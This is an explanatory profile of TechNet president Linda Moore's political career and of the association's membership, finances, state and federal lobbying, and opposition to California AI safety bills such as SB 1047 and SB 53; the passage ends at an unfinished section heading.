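# Linda Moore and TechNet: a career in politics and technology lobbying

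## Who is Linda Moore, and how did a political operative come to lead a technology association?

Linda Moore is an American political strategist and lobbyist who has been president and chief executive of TechNet, a trade association of US technology companies, since 2014. She had previously worked in Democratic politics, on presidential campaigns, in Bill Clinton's White House and for a centrist senator, and was new to the technology industry. TechNet has more than 100 member companies, according to its 2026 biography *Linda Moore*, and Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all belonged. It is unrelated to the military conferences and the Microsoft website of the same name. Some of its members build the most advanced AI systems. TechNet argues the industry's case when lawmakers draft rules for those systems, and Moore is its chief spokesperson.

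A few terms recur in that argument. A trade association is a body that companies in one industry fund to represent them before government and the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; several bills define it as a model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Patchwork is the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must follow at once, and Moore cites it as the reason for preemption. In a CEO Update interview, *Moore tackles tough issues at TechNet as IT advances pose societal problems*, Moore applied the argument to consumer privacy, saying that a federal law that left state privacy laws in place would be "the 51st privacy standard, not the one national standard that we need". The interview is undated, but Moore's remarks about the coming 2024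 election and the new wave of interest in AI place it in mid-2023.

### Career before 2014

Most public information about Moore's career comes from Moore or TechNet, and independent records confirm only parts of it. Moore is a Texan who graduated from the University of Texas at Austin in 1984, according to TechNet's *President and CEO*, an older official biography that dates from 2016 or later. Her degree was in English, but she told Technical.ly, a technology news site, that politics had become her great interest before her final year of college. She first worked on presidential and Senate campaigns. This is the least documented part of her career, because TechNet's biographies count five presidential campaigns without naming the candidates or her role in any of them.

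Moore was also field director of the Democratic Leadership Council, a group that moderate Southern politicians founded in the mid-1980s to move the Democratic Party toward the centre. *The Democratic Leadership Council*, a University of Utah paper on the group's education policy, credits its success to a "Third Way" that avoided the old labels of liberal and conservative. The group struggled for attention until its executive director, Al From, travelled to Little Rock in 1989 and asked Governor Bill Clinton of Arkansas to become its chairman. Clinton was elected president in 1992 and brought the group's ideas to the White House, where Moore also went to work.

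At the White House, Moore was deputy political director, with the rank of special assistant to the president, the third tier of senior staff. The best independent evidence that she held the job is a Clinton Library photograph whose caption, dated April 13, 2000, identifies her as deputy director of the Office of Political Affairs, talking with the president and two colleagues. One of the colleagues was Minyon Moore, who by then ran the office, according to the library's profile of her, though the caption gives her previous title, probably by mistake. The profile says the office's director was the principal political adviser to the president, the vice president, the first lady and senior staff, and was in charge of planning outreach and directing the White House's political activities. Linda Moore's share of that work as deputy is less clear.

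How long Moore spent there is also uncertain. The Benton Institute's *Linda Moore to head TechNet*, a summary of press coverage from 2014, gives eight years in the political office, which would be the whole of Clinton's presidency. But the summary is imprecise about other durations, and the photograph establishes only one date near the end.

Moore then worked as a senior adviser to Evan Bayh, a moderate Democratic senator from Indiana. The Benton Institute's summary calls Moore a "long-time aide", which is consistent with the dates available. CEO Update says Moore spent more than 17 years in government before TechNet. If eight of those were in the White House, about nine were in the Senate. Bayh left the Senate in January 2011.

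In the autumn of 2011 Moore was a resident fellow at Harvard's Institute of Politics, where she led a weekly seminar on the decline of centrists, the growth of polarization in both parties, and the effect of both on policy. The subject related to her own career, since Bayh and the Democratic Leadership Council belonged to the political centre. The Harvard Gazette's notice of that term's fellows, which lists her as Linda Moore Forbes, supports the fellowship, while the year and the seminar's subject come from the biographies. In March 2012 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, appointed Moore to the US national commission for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. TechNet lists no other post before 2014.

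### The 2014 appointment

On April 29, 2013, TechNet announced that its chief executive, Rey Ramsey, was leaving for an "exciting private sector endeavor". *Ramsey to step down as CEO of TechNet* (Bryant, 2013) reported that the association had revenue of $6.7 million in 2011 and that Ramsey took home $525,000. Alix Burns, a former TechNet vice president who ran a firm called Bay Bridge Strategies, became acting chief executive during the search. About nine months passed between the announcement of Ramsey's departure and Moore's selection early in 2014, though the Benton Institute's summary calls the search "nearly year-long".

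According to the same summary, the choice of Moore was "a major shift in strategy" because Ramsey had a background in business and technology, while Moore fit the profile of a traditional trade association executive. An association that wants more influence in Washington often hires a political veteran who has contacts in Congress, understands lobbying and can win the respect of member companies.

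That reading is fair for Ramsey, although it makes Ramsey sound more like an industry figure than the record supports. Ramsey's previous job was at One Economy, which *Association departures and arrivals (May 3, 2013)* (CEO Update, 2013) describes as a nonprofit that provided broadband access and online resources to poor people. *Broadband People Column* (Casey, 2009), which reported Ramsey's move, described TechNet as a "fundraising organization" for the technology industry, so political work was already central to the association before Moore arrived.

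Moore was not the first White House political aide to run TechNet. In 2005 it hired Lezlee Westine, who was President George W. Bush's director of public liaison and reported to Karl Rove, Bush's chief political strategist. Mark (2005) noted in *White House Official to Head TechNet* that the association, based in Palo Alto, would open its first Washington office when Westine took over. Unlike Moore, Westine had already worked at TechNet, spending four years there before she joined the Bush administration. Moore's 2014 appointment is better understood as a return to an earlier type of leader, though she was a Democrat and an outsider to the industry.

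TechNet had reasons to want a political operative. At the start of April 2014, its executives spent a day at the White House and with congressional leaders of both parties, pressing for changes to patent litigation, privacy protections, taxes and immigration. Newmyer (2014) covered the visit for Fortune in *Disrupters storm D.C. (sorta)*. The Senate had passed an immigration bill the previous summer, but it was stuck in the House. John Chambers, the head of Cisco and a co-founder of TechNet, said the association was "impatient".

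TechNet also faced growing competition. Newer groups such as the Internet Association and FWD.us, founded by Mark Zuckerberg, also claimed to represent technology companies, and Newmyer thought the resulting confusion had probably not helped the industry. TechNet's other co-founder, the venture capitalist John Doerr, answered that no rival matched its direct involvement of chief executives, its state programs and its fundraising for sympathetic policymakers "regardless of party". The executives were TechNet's public face that day, and Newmyer's article does not mention Moore.

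### A "perpetual campaign"

Moore has never claimed technical expertise. When she was interviewing for the post, her sister asked what she knew about technology, and Moore replied that the job was really government advocacy. "I'm not an engineer. I don't write code," she told CEO Update. "My role really is to be a terrific representative for the industry." She thinks leading an association properly means "running a perpetual campaign for your industry". She also likened TechNet's board of well-known executives to the politicians she had worked for, because both need an aide who looks after their reputations.

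Like a political campaign, TechNet had to expand its coalition on privacy beyond those who already agreed with it. Moore told CEO Update that many policymakers and consumers assumed a privacy law would apply only to technology companies. TechNet therefore set up United for Privacy to recruit other industries. Moore cited a grocery store, a dry cleaner, a gym and a car dealer as examples of businesses with a stake in the law. Hearing from local businesses like these, rather than only from Google, gives a legislator a different impression of who wants the bill.

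A campaign also needs someone to state its grievances in terms that matter to the audience. In Moore's first year, the grievance arose from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had exposed US government surveillance programs in 2013. According to CEO Update's *CEO DATELINE* (2014), Moore told the Boston Business Journal that the revelations had damaged the reputations of several member companies and that US firms abroad were "facing protectionism". She presented a complaint about members' sales as a problem for American trade.

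When Technical.ly interviewed Moore, apparently in August 2021, she described her duties as recruiting and keeping members, hearing their concerns, and making their case to federal and state officials. The issues at the time were antitrust, infrastructure, broadband, a national privacy law, the chip shortage and climate change. Moore called the job a blend of policy, politics and communications strategy. TechNet gives job applicants a demanding writing and editing test, which perhaps reflects Moore's English degree and her view that the association's product is persuasion. She also told CEO Update, with some pride, that Uber and Lyft were among TechNet's smallest members when she arrived and that TechNet did "a ton of work" for them as they grew.

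Moore's description of the role affects how to interpret her statements. A campaign spokesperson states the candidate's position, regardless of their own opinion. Moore's public remarks on AI are therefore good evidence of TechNet's position at the time, but much weaker evidence of what she personally believes or what any single member company wants.

### What a centrist Democratic background explains

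Moore's background explains why TechNet's board would have found her a plausible candidate in 2014. Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, and Republicans held the House. Moore had worked at the White House and in the Senate, and came from the wing of the Democratic Party most used to dealing with Republicans. The Harvard seminar suggests that she had also thought about what happens to legislation when the moderates who used to broker it retire or lose their seats.

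Moore's political background explains less about how TechNet works with Republicans. To reach them, she hired people who had worked for Republicans. Next TV's *Burgos Joins TechNet to Expand Federal Advocacy* reported that in 2016 TechNet hired Alex Burgos, who had been deputy chief of staff and communications director to Marco Rubio, the Republican senator from Florida, and had advised Rubio's presidential campaign. Moore praised his "deep relationships" in a statement. TechNet also hired David Toomey from the Federal Communications Commission as director of federal policy. Next TV's *FCC's Toomey Joins TechNet* reported that he had earlier been an aide to several Democrats in Congress. Only weeks into Moore's tenure, Doerr described raising money for policymakers of either party as a long-standing practice, which suggests that TechNet worked with both parties before she arrived. TechNet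 has also kept Moore in the post through both of Donald Trump's presidencies, so its leader evidently doesn't have to share the president's party.

Moore's political background explains least about what TechNet lobbies for. In 2005, under Westine, a Republican appointee, the association wanted better mathematics and science education, retraining for displaced workers, faster spread of broadband, and attention to cybersecurity. Moore named all of these among TechNet's concerns in her interviews with Technical.ly and CEO Update sixteen to eighteen years later. Since these priorities stayed in place when leadership passed from a Bush aide to a Clinton aide, they most likely come from the member companies.

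TechNet has changed how it describes Moore over the years. Its older biography refers to her "long history in moderate Democratic politics" and names the Democratic Leadership Council, the Clinton White House, Bayh and Hillary Clinton. So does ITIF's *Linda Moore*, a profile on the Washington technology think tank's site that includes honours up to 2021. TechNet's 2026 biography calls her a veteran of the White House, Capitol Hill and five presidential campaigns, and mentions neither a party nor any politician she worked for.

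## What is TechNet, who pays for it, and how does it lobby?

John Doerr and John Chambers founded TechNet in 1997. In its early years it was as much a fundraising group as a lobby. A Democratic wing and a Republican wing each raised money for their own party, while other staff worked on policy. A former communications director told eWeek's *The D.C. Insider* (2001) that both wings and the policy director had to agree on a press release, which "could take weeks". The roughly 300 members were chief executives and other industry leaders. They claimed credit for a vote in Congress to admit more foreign workers and a law limiting shareholder lawsuits. Rob Atkinson, then at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, said TechNet had become "more of a dating service" where politicians met chief executives and collected contributions.

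TechNet also changed leaders often. Early in 2001 it hired Rick White, a Republican who had represented Microsoft's home district in Congress. He promised to stay at least three years. Lezlee Westine and Rey Ramsey followed him, and Moore has stayed longer than any of the three.

### Members and votes

TechNet's members today are companies. In April 2026 it had more than 100, up from nearly 100 when CEO Update profiled Moore in 2023, and together they had five million employees. Not all are technology companies in the usual sense. Recent recruits include a pet-care marketplace, an immigration law firm and the College Board, a college preparation organization.

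Developers of AI models joined TechNet only recently. Most of TechNet's announcements are undated, but their order in its *Member Announcements* gives approximate dates. OpenAI joined first, together with Scale AI, which supplies training data. TechNet quoted Moore as saying that their joining strengthened its position as the leading US group working with lawmakers on AI regulation. Anthropic was in the next group, along with the payments company Block. Both announcements came before October 1, 2024, when Axios reported that Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, had joined with four others. TechNet announced Liquid AI's membership after January 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was one of five members TechNet welcomed shortly after its lobby day in March 2026.

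According to Axios, companies are drawn to TechNet because, as they grow and Congress takes up issues that affect them, they want a group that will support them and fight bills they dislike.

A ten-member executive council acts as TechNet's board and elects its own chair. The current chair is Mamoon Hamid, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm that Doerr chairs. Hamid replaced Aparna Bawa of Zoom. Axios' *TechNet taps Zoom COO to lead board* (2025) reported Bawa's appointment in January 2025, and Bawa stepped down in 2026, before the end of a two-year term. TechNet's announcement of the change is undated, but a TechNet council list from June 2026 still shows the old membership. Google and Amazon each have a seat, and the other members come from Intuit, Nasdaq, Box, Etsy, Proof, CrowdSmart and TechNexus Venture Collaborative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have no one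 on the council.

Moore told CEO Update that all members have "the same vote", whether they are small startups or "the largest company on the planet". She did not explain what they vote on, or whether a majority is enough to commit TechNet to a position. TechNet described a looser process in its 2023 tax filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *Technology Network*, saying that it develops policy positions "in collaboration with its members" and publishes them on its website. Equal votes would not give members equal influence, because a large company can send staff to every committee meeting and a startup usually can't. A member can also lose an internal disagreement, as Anthropic has over state AI bills.

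### The money

Member companies provide almost all of TechNet's revenue. About 98 percent of its 2023 revenue came from its programs, according to Intellispect, and AssociationExecs' *TechNet* lists membership dues and "supplemental dues" as the main sources in 2024. The totals do not show how much each company pays.

CEO Update gave TechNet's revenue as $6.4 million, its net assets as $1.8 million and its staff as 23. The financial figures came from the 2021 tax filing and were already well out of date. Siviq's *Technology Network DBA Technet*, which compiles the association's annual Form 990 filings, has figures up to 2024:

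| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.5m | $3.5m | −$0.4m |
| 2014 | $4.2m | $3.2m | $0.6m |
| 2020 | $4.3m | $4.2m | $1.4m |
| 2021 | $6.4m | $6.0m | $1.8m |
| 2022 | $10.4m | $9.5m | $2.8m |
| 2023 | $13.7m | $12.4m | $4.0m |
| 2024 | $15.8m | $15.7m | $4.0m |

Moore took over an association whose debts exceeded its assets, and it moved into the black in her first year. Revenue then hardly changed until 2020, but almost quadrupled over the next four years. AI cannot fully explain the growth, because most of the increase in 2021 and 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. TechNet told CEO Update that its membership had risen 52 percent in three years, but revenue more than tripled between 2020 and 2023, so the average member must have been paying considerably more.

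By 2023 TechNet had 33 employees, and Moore's compensation was $983,464. TechNet spent $1.8 million on outside lobbying fees. Its highest-paid contractor was Precision Strategies, which received $870,000 for public relations and communications. Of the five contractors in the filing, only Crossroads Strategies, at $240,000, worked purely on advocacy. Spending on communications as well as advocacy fits Moore's idea of the job as a perpetual campaign.

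TechNet spends less on federal lobbying than its larger members do. It spent $370,000 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $570,000 a year earlier, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, an advocacy group critical of the industry. In the second quarter it spent $440,000, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million that quarter, Anthropic $1.97 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, $5.3 million.

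The subjects of TechNet's lobbying have narrowed, at least according to its disclosures. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), TechNet's disclosure for the second quarter of 2025, covers fourteen issue areas, including immigration, tax and labor. TechNet's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the same quarter a year later, covers eight. It omits those three and adds AI copyright and a bill called the CHATBOT Act. Only one of the four in-house lobbyists, Elizabeth O'Bagy, appears in both reports, so some of the difference may come from how a new team fills in the form. TechNet was still active on labor policy in April 2026, when it submitted comments on a federal rule about who counts as an employee.

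### From bill to letter

Much of TechNet's work takes place in state capitals. Eight regional executive directors and one deputy cover all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. The director for Texas and the South, for instance, covers six states and Puerto Rico, according to TechNet.

TechNet's staff track bills as legislators introduce and amend them, and send members a weekly report on the important ones. The regional director then meets the member companies in a policy committee to discuss strategy. Once TechNet has a position, the director presents it to legislators in meetings, letters and testimony. In some states TechNet also hires a local lobbyist. Its Virginia registration, published by the Virginia Public Access Project, lists both the director for the Mid-Atlantic region and a contract lobbyist from the firm The 51 Group.

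CalMatters' *Tech Net*, a database of advocacy in the California legislature, has 197 entries for testimony on TechNet's behalf, though it omits the years 2019 to 2022. On July 2, 2024, one TechNet lobbyist, Dylan Hoffman, testified on eight bills before two committees. The database also lists 88 of TechNet's positions on bills, including its opposition to SB 1047, the 2024 bill on frontier model safety.

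TechNet's letter of April 6, 2026 on a California bill, AB 1700, is typical of this system. The bill would create an e-Safety Commission to write guidelines on age compliance, review technologies for checking users' ages and oversee enforcement of online protections for young people. Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, wrote to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection. The subject line of *AB 1700 (Lowenthal)* (2026) reads "OPPOSE" rather than "oppose unless amended", which would have offered to withdraw the opposition if the bill were changed.

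Boykin agreed with the bill's aim of keeping young people safe online but called it "a work in progress". He said it left open the commission's powers, its relationship to existing regulators, and how enforcement would work across so many kinds of company. He mainly argued that California did not need a new body because the attorney general already enforced many laws on social media companies and had said that existing privacy, consumer protection and civil rights law applied to AI. To support the claim about social media, he cited a press release about legislation that the attorney general had introduced with Bauer-Kahan. Boykin suggested "a more targeted approach" to any harm that current law missed, but he did not name such a harm or propose any wording.

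The California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, another technology lobby, also signed the letter, which showed the committee that the objection extended beyond TechNet's members. No member company signed separately, so the letter doesn't show which members cared about the bill or whether any disagreed.

TechNet's main federal event is TechNet Day, when executives from member companies travel to Washington each spring. In March 2026 they met nearly 40 members of Congress and senior administration officials, according to TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*. The published agenda included a federal AI framework that would preempt conflicting state laws (TechNet, 2026). TechNet also holds a conference for state legislators every autumn. The 2025 conference, in Orlando, brought together 22 policymakers and nearly 120 company representatives.

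Besides letters and meetings, TechNet uses advertising, court briefs and political fundraising. In August 2025 it ran advertisements about the risks of AB 1018, a California bill on discrimination by automated decision systems. Its Innovation Legal Center files briefs in court cases that matter to members, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on whether copyright law allows AI training. TechNet still holds political fundraisers, but its federal political action committee, through which it makes campaign donations, is now small. The committee spent $45,466 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Technology Network (Technet) Federal Pac*. In the 2000 cycle, TechNet gave federal candidates $137,034.

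TechNet's newest tool is the Innovation Research Center, which it launched on December 22, 2025 to produce reports, polls and policy briefs. Moore said there was an urgent need for "reliable, nonpartisan data", but TechNet put its head of communications, April Mellody, in charge, with support from Jarrett Catlin, its adviser on state AI policy. A month before the launch, TechNet publicized a poll in which 75 percent of respondents wanted a single national policy on AI development, which TechNet was also asking Congress for. TechNet's *Research Polling* now lists that poll alongside the center's launch. The center's work may well be nonpartisan, since TechNet lobbies both parties, but TechNet has a stake in the findings.

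### 808 bills and 87 percent

In 2025 TechNet's state team "engaged on 808 bills" and its position prevailed 87 percent of the time, according to TechNet's *State Policy Agenda*. TechNet's older *Benefits Membership* page gives the same rate for 2024, on 775 bills. Neither page explains what counts as engaging on a bill or as prevailing.

The obvious way to measure TechNet's success is to count the bills it supports that pass and the bills it opposes that fail. Other lobbies do something similar. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *89th FULL Sine Die Report* (2025) lists as a "win" an abortion bill that the bishops opposed and that died in a House committee. This method would count the failure of AB 1700 as a success for TechNet even if the bill failed because of its cost or a crowded calendar.

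Most bills fail anyway. The Transparency Coalition (2025) tracked nearly 600 AI bills in 45 states in 2025, and by late October 73 had become law and about 88 percent had not. Opposing every one of those bills and doing nothing else would therefore have produced a slightly better record than TechNet's. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a larger database of 1,065 state AI bills active that year and also concluded that very few became law.

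TechNet does not oppose every bill, however. Of ten positions from 2024 in the CalMatters database, it supported four bills and opposed six. If that split held for all 808 bills, and 12 percent of them passed regardless of what TechNet did, a lobby with no influence would prevail on 88 percent of the bills it opposed and 12 percent of those it supported, or about 58 percent overall. Against that baseline, 87 percent would be impressive. If TechNet opposed nearly all 808, 87 percent would be close to what a lobby with no influence would achieve.

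The result also depends on which bills TechNet chose. State legislators introduced more than 135,500 bills in 2025, according to FiscalNote's *2025 State Sessions Recap* (2025), so TechNet engaged on fewer than one in 150. If it concentrated on bills with a serious chance of passing, stopping them would be harder than the average failure rate implies. But it could also have counted bills that took almost no effort. Wisconsin Ethics Commission records show that TechNet registered support for a bill on benefits for delivery and ride-hailing drivers while stating that it did not intend to communicate with anyone about it. TechNet spent $906.56 on lobbying in Wisconsin in the first half of 2025, and its lobbyist there reported eight hours of work, according to the commission's *Tyler Diers*. It is unclear whether the 808 bills include any like that one.

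Amendments also make the 87 percent figure hard to judge. A lobby often gets what it wants by having a bill weakened before it passes. TechNet could reasonably call that a success, but the final vote would not show it. To judge the figure, an outsider would need a list of the bills with TechNet's original position on each, the changes it asked for and the outcome.

In its biography of Moore, TechNet says *WIRED* magazine called it "tech's most powerful advocacy group", but gives no article, author or date. TechNet uses the same words on its home page to recruit members, without mentioning *WIRED*. Because the original article has not been identified, it is impossible to tell when the magazine made this judgment or which other groups it was comparing TechNet with.

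## How did AI become central to TechNet's work, and what did it do about California's AI safety bills?

AI became a large part of TechNet's work in 2023, after ChatGPT drew lawmakers' attention to it. Moore told CEO Update that year that a "new wave" of interest had built within a few months. By February 2024, before many state legislatures had convened, TechNet was tracking 297 state AI bills, up from 69 the year before, Moore said in the podcast interview *TechNet CEO Linda Moore on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (Washington AI Network, 2024).

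Moore supported AI regulation in principle from the start. When CEO Update asked whether AI needed guardrails, she said they were "important and needed", but she was vaguer about what they should be. She pointed to frameworks that Microsoft and Google had each published and said everyone was still in "fact-finding and understanding mode". According to TechNet's *Moore*, she had told Bloomberg TV in May 2023 that such company frameworks were "the right way to go", though she also expected federal rules within about a year. In a TechNet statement on AI accountability policy, she said she wanted rules that reduced risk without "overly broad requirements".

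Moore was more specific about deepfakes in the 2024 election, which she expected to be lawmakers' main concern. TechNet urged the Federal Election Commission to use its existing powers against deliberately misleading AI-generated campaign material.

### AI for America

On July 24, 2023, three days after leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, TechNet announced a $25 million public affairs campaign called AI for America. In the announcement, Moore complained that too much of the debate had focused on "hypotheticals" and too little on how AI was already improving people's lives. Axios, which first reported the campaign, wrote that the industry needed to persuade people that AI "isn't all scary" to head off onerous legislation.

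Moore's examples of safe AI use included navigation, spell-checking and robot vacuum cleaners. These have little in common with the frontier models that worried lawmakers, so decades of using them safely are weak evidence that the newer systems are safe. By December, when the first advertisements appeared, Moore still criticized "hypotheticals" but also called it crucial to address AI's "genuine risks".

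The campaign began with a six-figure purchase of television and digital advertising in the Washington, D.C., market, according to TechNet. In early 2024 it expanded to California, Colorado, Florida and New York. Moore said these states were considering AI legislation and that the advertisements would help TechNet "educate and engage with" policymakers and their constituents. The campaign later added a video series, which opened with the chief data officer of Intuit, a TechNet member, talking about small businesses.

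It is unclear how much of the $25 million TechNet spent. It said it was funding the campaign itself, but its total expenses for 2023 and 2024, including salaries and rent, were about $28 million, according to tax filings compiled by Siviq. Its spending over those two years exceeded the 2022 level by a combined $9 million or so, and some of that paid for a larger staff. Unless members paid for advertising directly, the campaign either continued well past 2024 or cost much less than announced.

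### SB 1047 and the coalition letter

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, dealt with the kind of harm that Moore had called hypothetical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis, describes the March 20 version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out a "hazardous capability". Such capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

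A developer that could not rule these out would need strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review annual certifications. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have to check who their customers were. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill.

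On March 26, 2024, eight trade associations wrote to the committee to oppose it. The California Chamber of Commerce led the letter, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association signed and published it (CCIA, 2024). Dylan Hoffman signed for TechNet. Moore's name is not on the letter, but some of its arguments resemble those she had made a month earlier, when she called the European Union's AI Act "very vague" and said that whoever creates a deepfake should be liable for it.

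The coalition objected that the 10^26 threshold would be obsolete within a year, that nobody could tell which other models would count as performing similarly, and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The clause on similar performance was meant to address the first objection by keeping the law current as training became more efficient. The committee's staff still agreed that the clause was unclear, because the bill did not say who would choose the benchmarks. Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that performance rises predictably with computing power and that no existing model had reached 10^26. That is a good reason to test the largest models, but it does not address the claim that small ones could be more dangerous.

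The coalition's most serious charge was that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. It argued that developers needed a safety determination before training but could only test a model by training it, which put them in "a perpetual catch-22". This misread the bill, which required a developer to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. A developer that could not make one could still train the model under the safeguards and test it afterwards, and the committee's staff expected most developers to do so.

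The bill did ban developers from starting training in one case, when there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The coalition could have made a stronger argument from this clause, because it is hard to judge the remaining risk of a model that does not exist yet.

The associations also objected that developers would be liable for other people's misuse, and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. The bill's definition of hazardous capability did include abilities that emerged only after outside experts had modified a model. But the bill required developers to take reasonable precautions, so the coalition exaggerated when it said they would be liable for failing to block "any" harmful use. The committee's staff conceded that "reasonable" appeared so often in the bill that companies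 might struggle to interpret it. The coalition's alternative of punishing the user would not address damage that a model caused autonomously, which was one of the harms the bill covered.

The coalition had a stronger case on open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run a copy. The March version required developers to be able to shut down every copy and derivative of a model, on any computer. No company can do that once strangers have downloaded the weights. Wiener later narrowed the requirement, and the final bill applied it to models that companies directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

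The coalition called the penalties excessive. Fines could reach 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Developers also had to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury. A court could order a company to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that made a good-faith mistake remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

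Finally, the associations argued that AI safety was a federal matter and that SB 1047 would add to a "patchwork" of inconsistent rules. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the riskiest models to share safety test results with the government, and federal agencies were writing guidelines. Moore had told Washington AI Network that Biden's team deserved "a lot of credit" for the order. The committee's staff answered that the bill used the same computing threshold as the order and was broadly consistent with it. The order was also a weak substitute for a law, because Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

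### The amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. The final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and based its fines on the cost of computing power alone. But it was stricter about audits, requiring developers to hire an independent auditor, whereas the March version had called for audits only "as appropriate".

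The amendments did not satisfy TechNet, which joined 13 other organizations on September 6, 2024, in asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which led this letter too, wrote that the amendments addressed issues "at the edges", such as the perjury clause, but left the main problems in place. It compared the bill to a law holding an engine's designer responsible for every dangerous car that someone else might build around the engine. The signatories said they would support "something similar" to the federal approach in California, through an executive order or a bill the following year.

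Some of TechNet's largest members shared its position. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had joined TechNet by October 2024, but it is unclear whether it was a member when TechNet signed either letter.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. The coalition had made both points in March. But Newsom rejected its argument for leaving regulation to the federal government, writing that a California-only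 approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention open models or liability for misuse by others.

The veto gave TechNet the result it wanted, but Newsom also committed himself to working on another bill.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. The new bill required the largest developers to publish a report with each new model and a framework explaining how they managed catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The bill did not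 require developers to show that a model was safe.

Even this lighter bill became narrower on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

| Provision | Earlier version | September 2025 version |
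|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Changes to the bill's scope | Attorney general could make them | Department of Technology could only recommend them |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |

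At that point TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. TechNet had opposed SB 1047 outright, and news reports that simply call it an opponent of SB 53 leave out this difference. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, but this does not seem to apply to TechNet, because its joint letter discusses the amendments of September 5.

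In the letter, the three associations thanked Wiener for the improvements and asked for further changes. They wanted the bill to cover risky models from small developers as well as large ones, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. This was consistent with their argument against SB 1047, and Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The request was still awkward because raising the revenue threshold was one of the changes made to address opposition.

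Other objections were weaker. The associations complained of "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", but $1 million was the maximum, and the amount depended on the violation's severity. They said companies might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident, but the bill let companies amend their reports later. They also worried about trade secrets, although developers could redact their published documents and the state had to keep the internal risk assessments confidential. Their request for 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty was more practical, and the bill offered no such period. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025.

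### Anthropic's disagreement with TechNet

Anthropic, which was apparently still a TechNet member, supported SB 53. It agreed with TechNet that federal rules would be better than "a patchwork of state regulations", but argued that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also shared some of the industry's criticism of SB 1047, saying that bill had suffered from "prescriptive technical mandates".

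Anthropic argued mainly that, without a law, companies building more powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and other leading developers published similar documents. The law would make these voluntary commitments binding on all of them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this, since the bill would cost it little and would bind its competitors, but that does not make the argument wrong.

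Judging by the committee's list, Anthropic was the only major frontier developer to register a position on SB 53 under its own name. The registered opponents were all business groups. A company that disliked the bill could let TechNet oppose it publicly. Anthropic had to register its own support because TechNet, its trade association, opposed the bill. How TechNet's members decided to oppose the bill is not public.

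TechNet also opposed AB 1064, a 2025 California bill on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The bill would have barred companies from offering them to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using these products entirely.

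## What national AI law has Moore asked for, and how has that changed?

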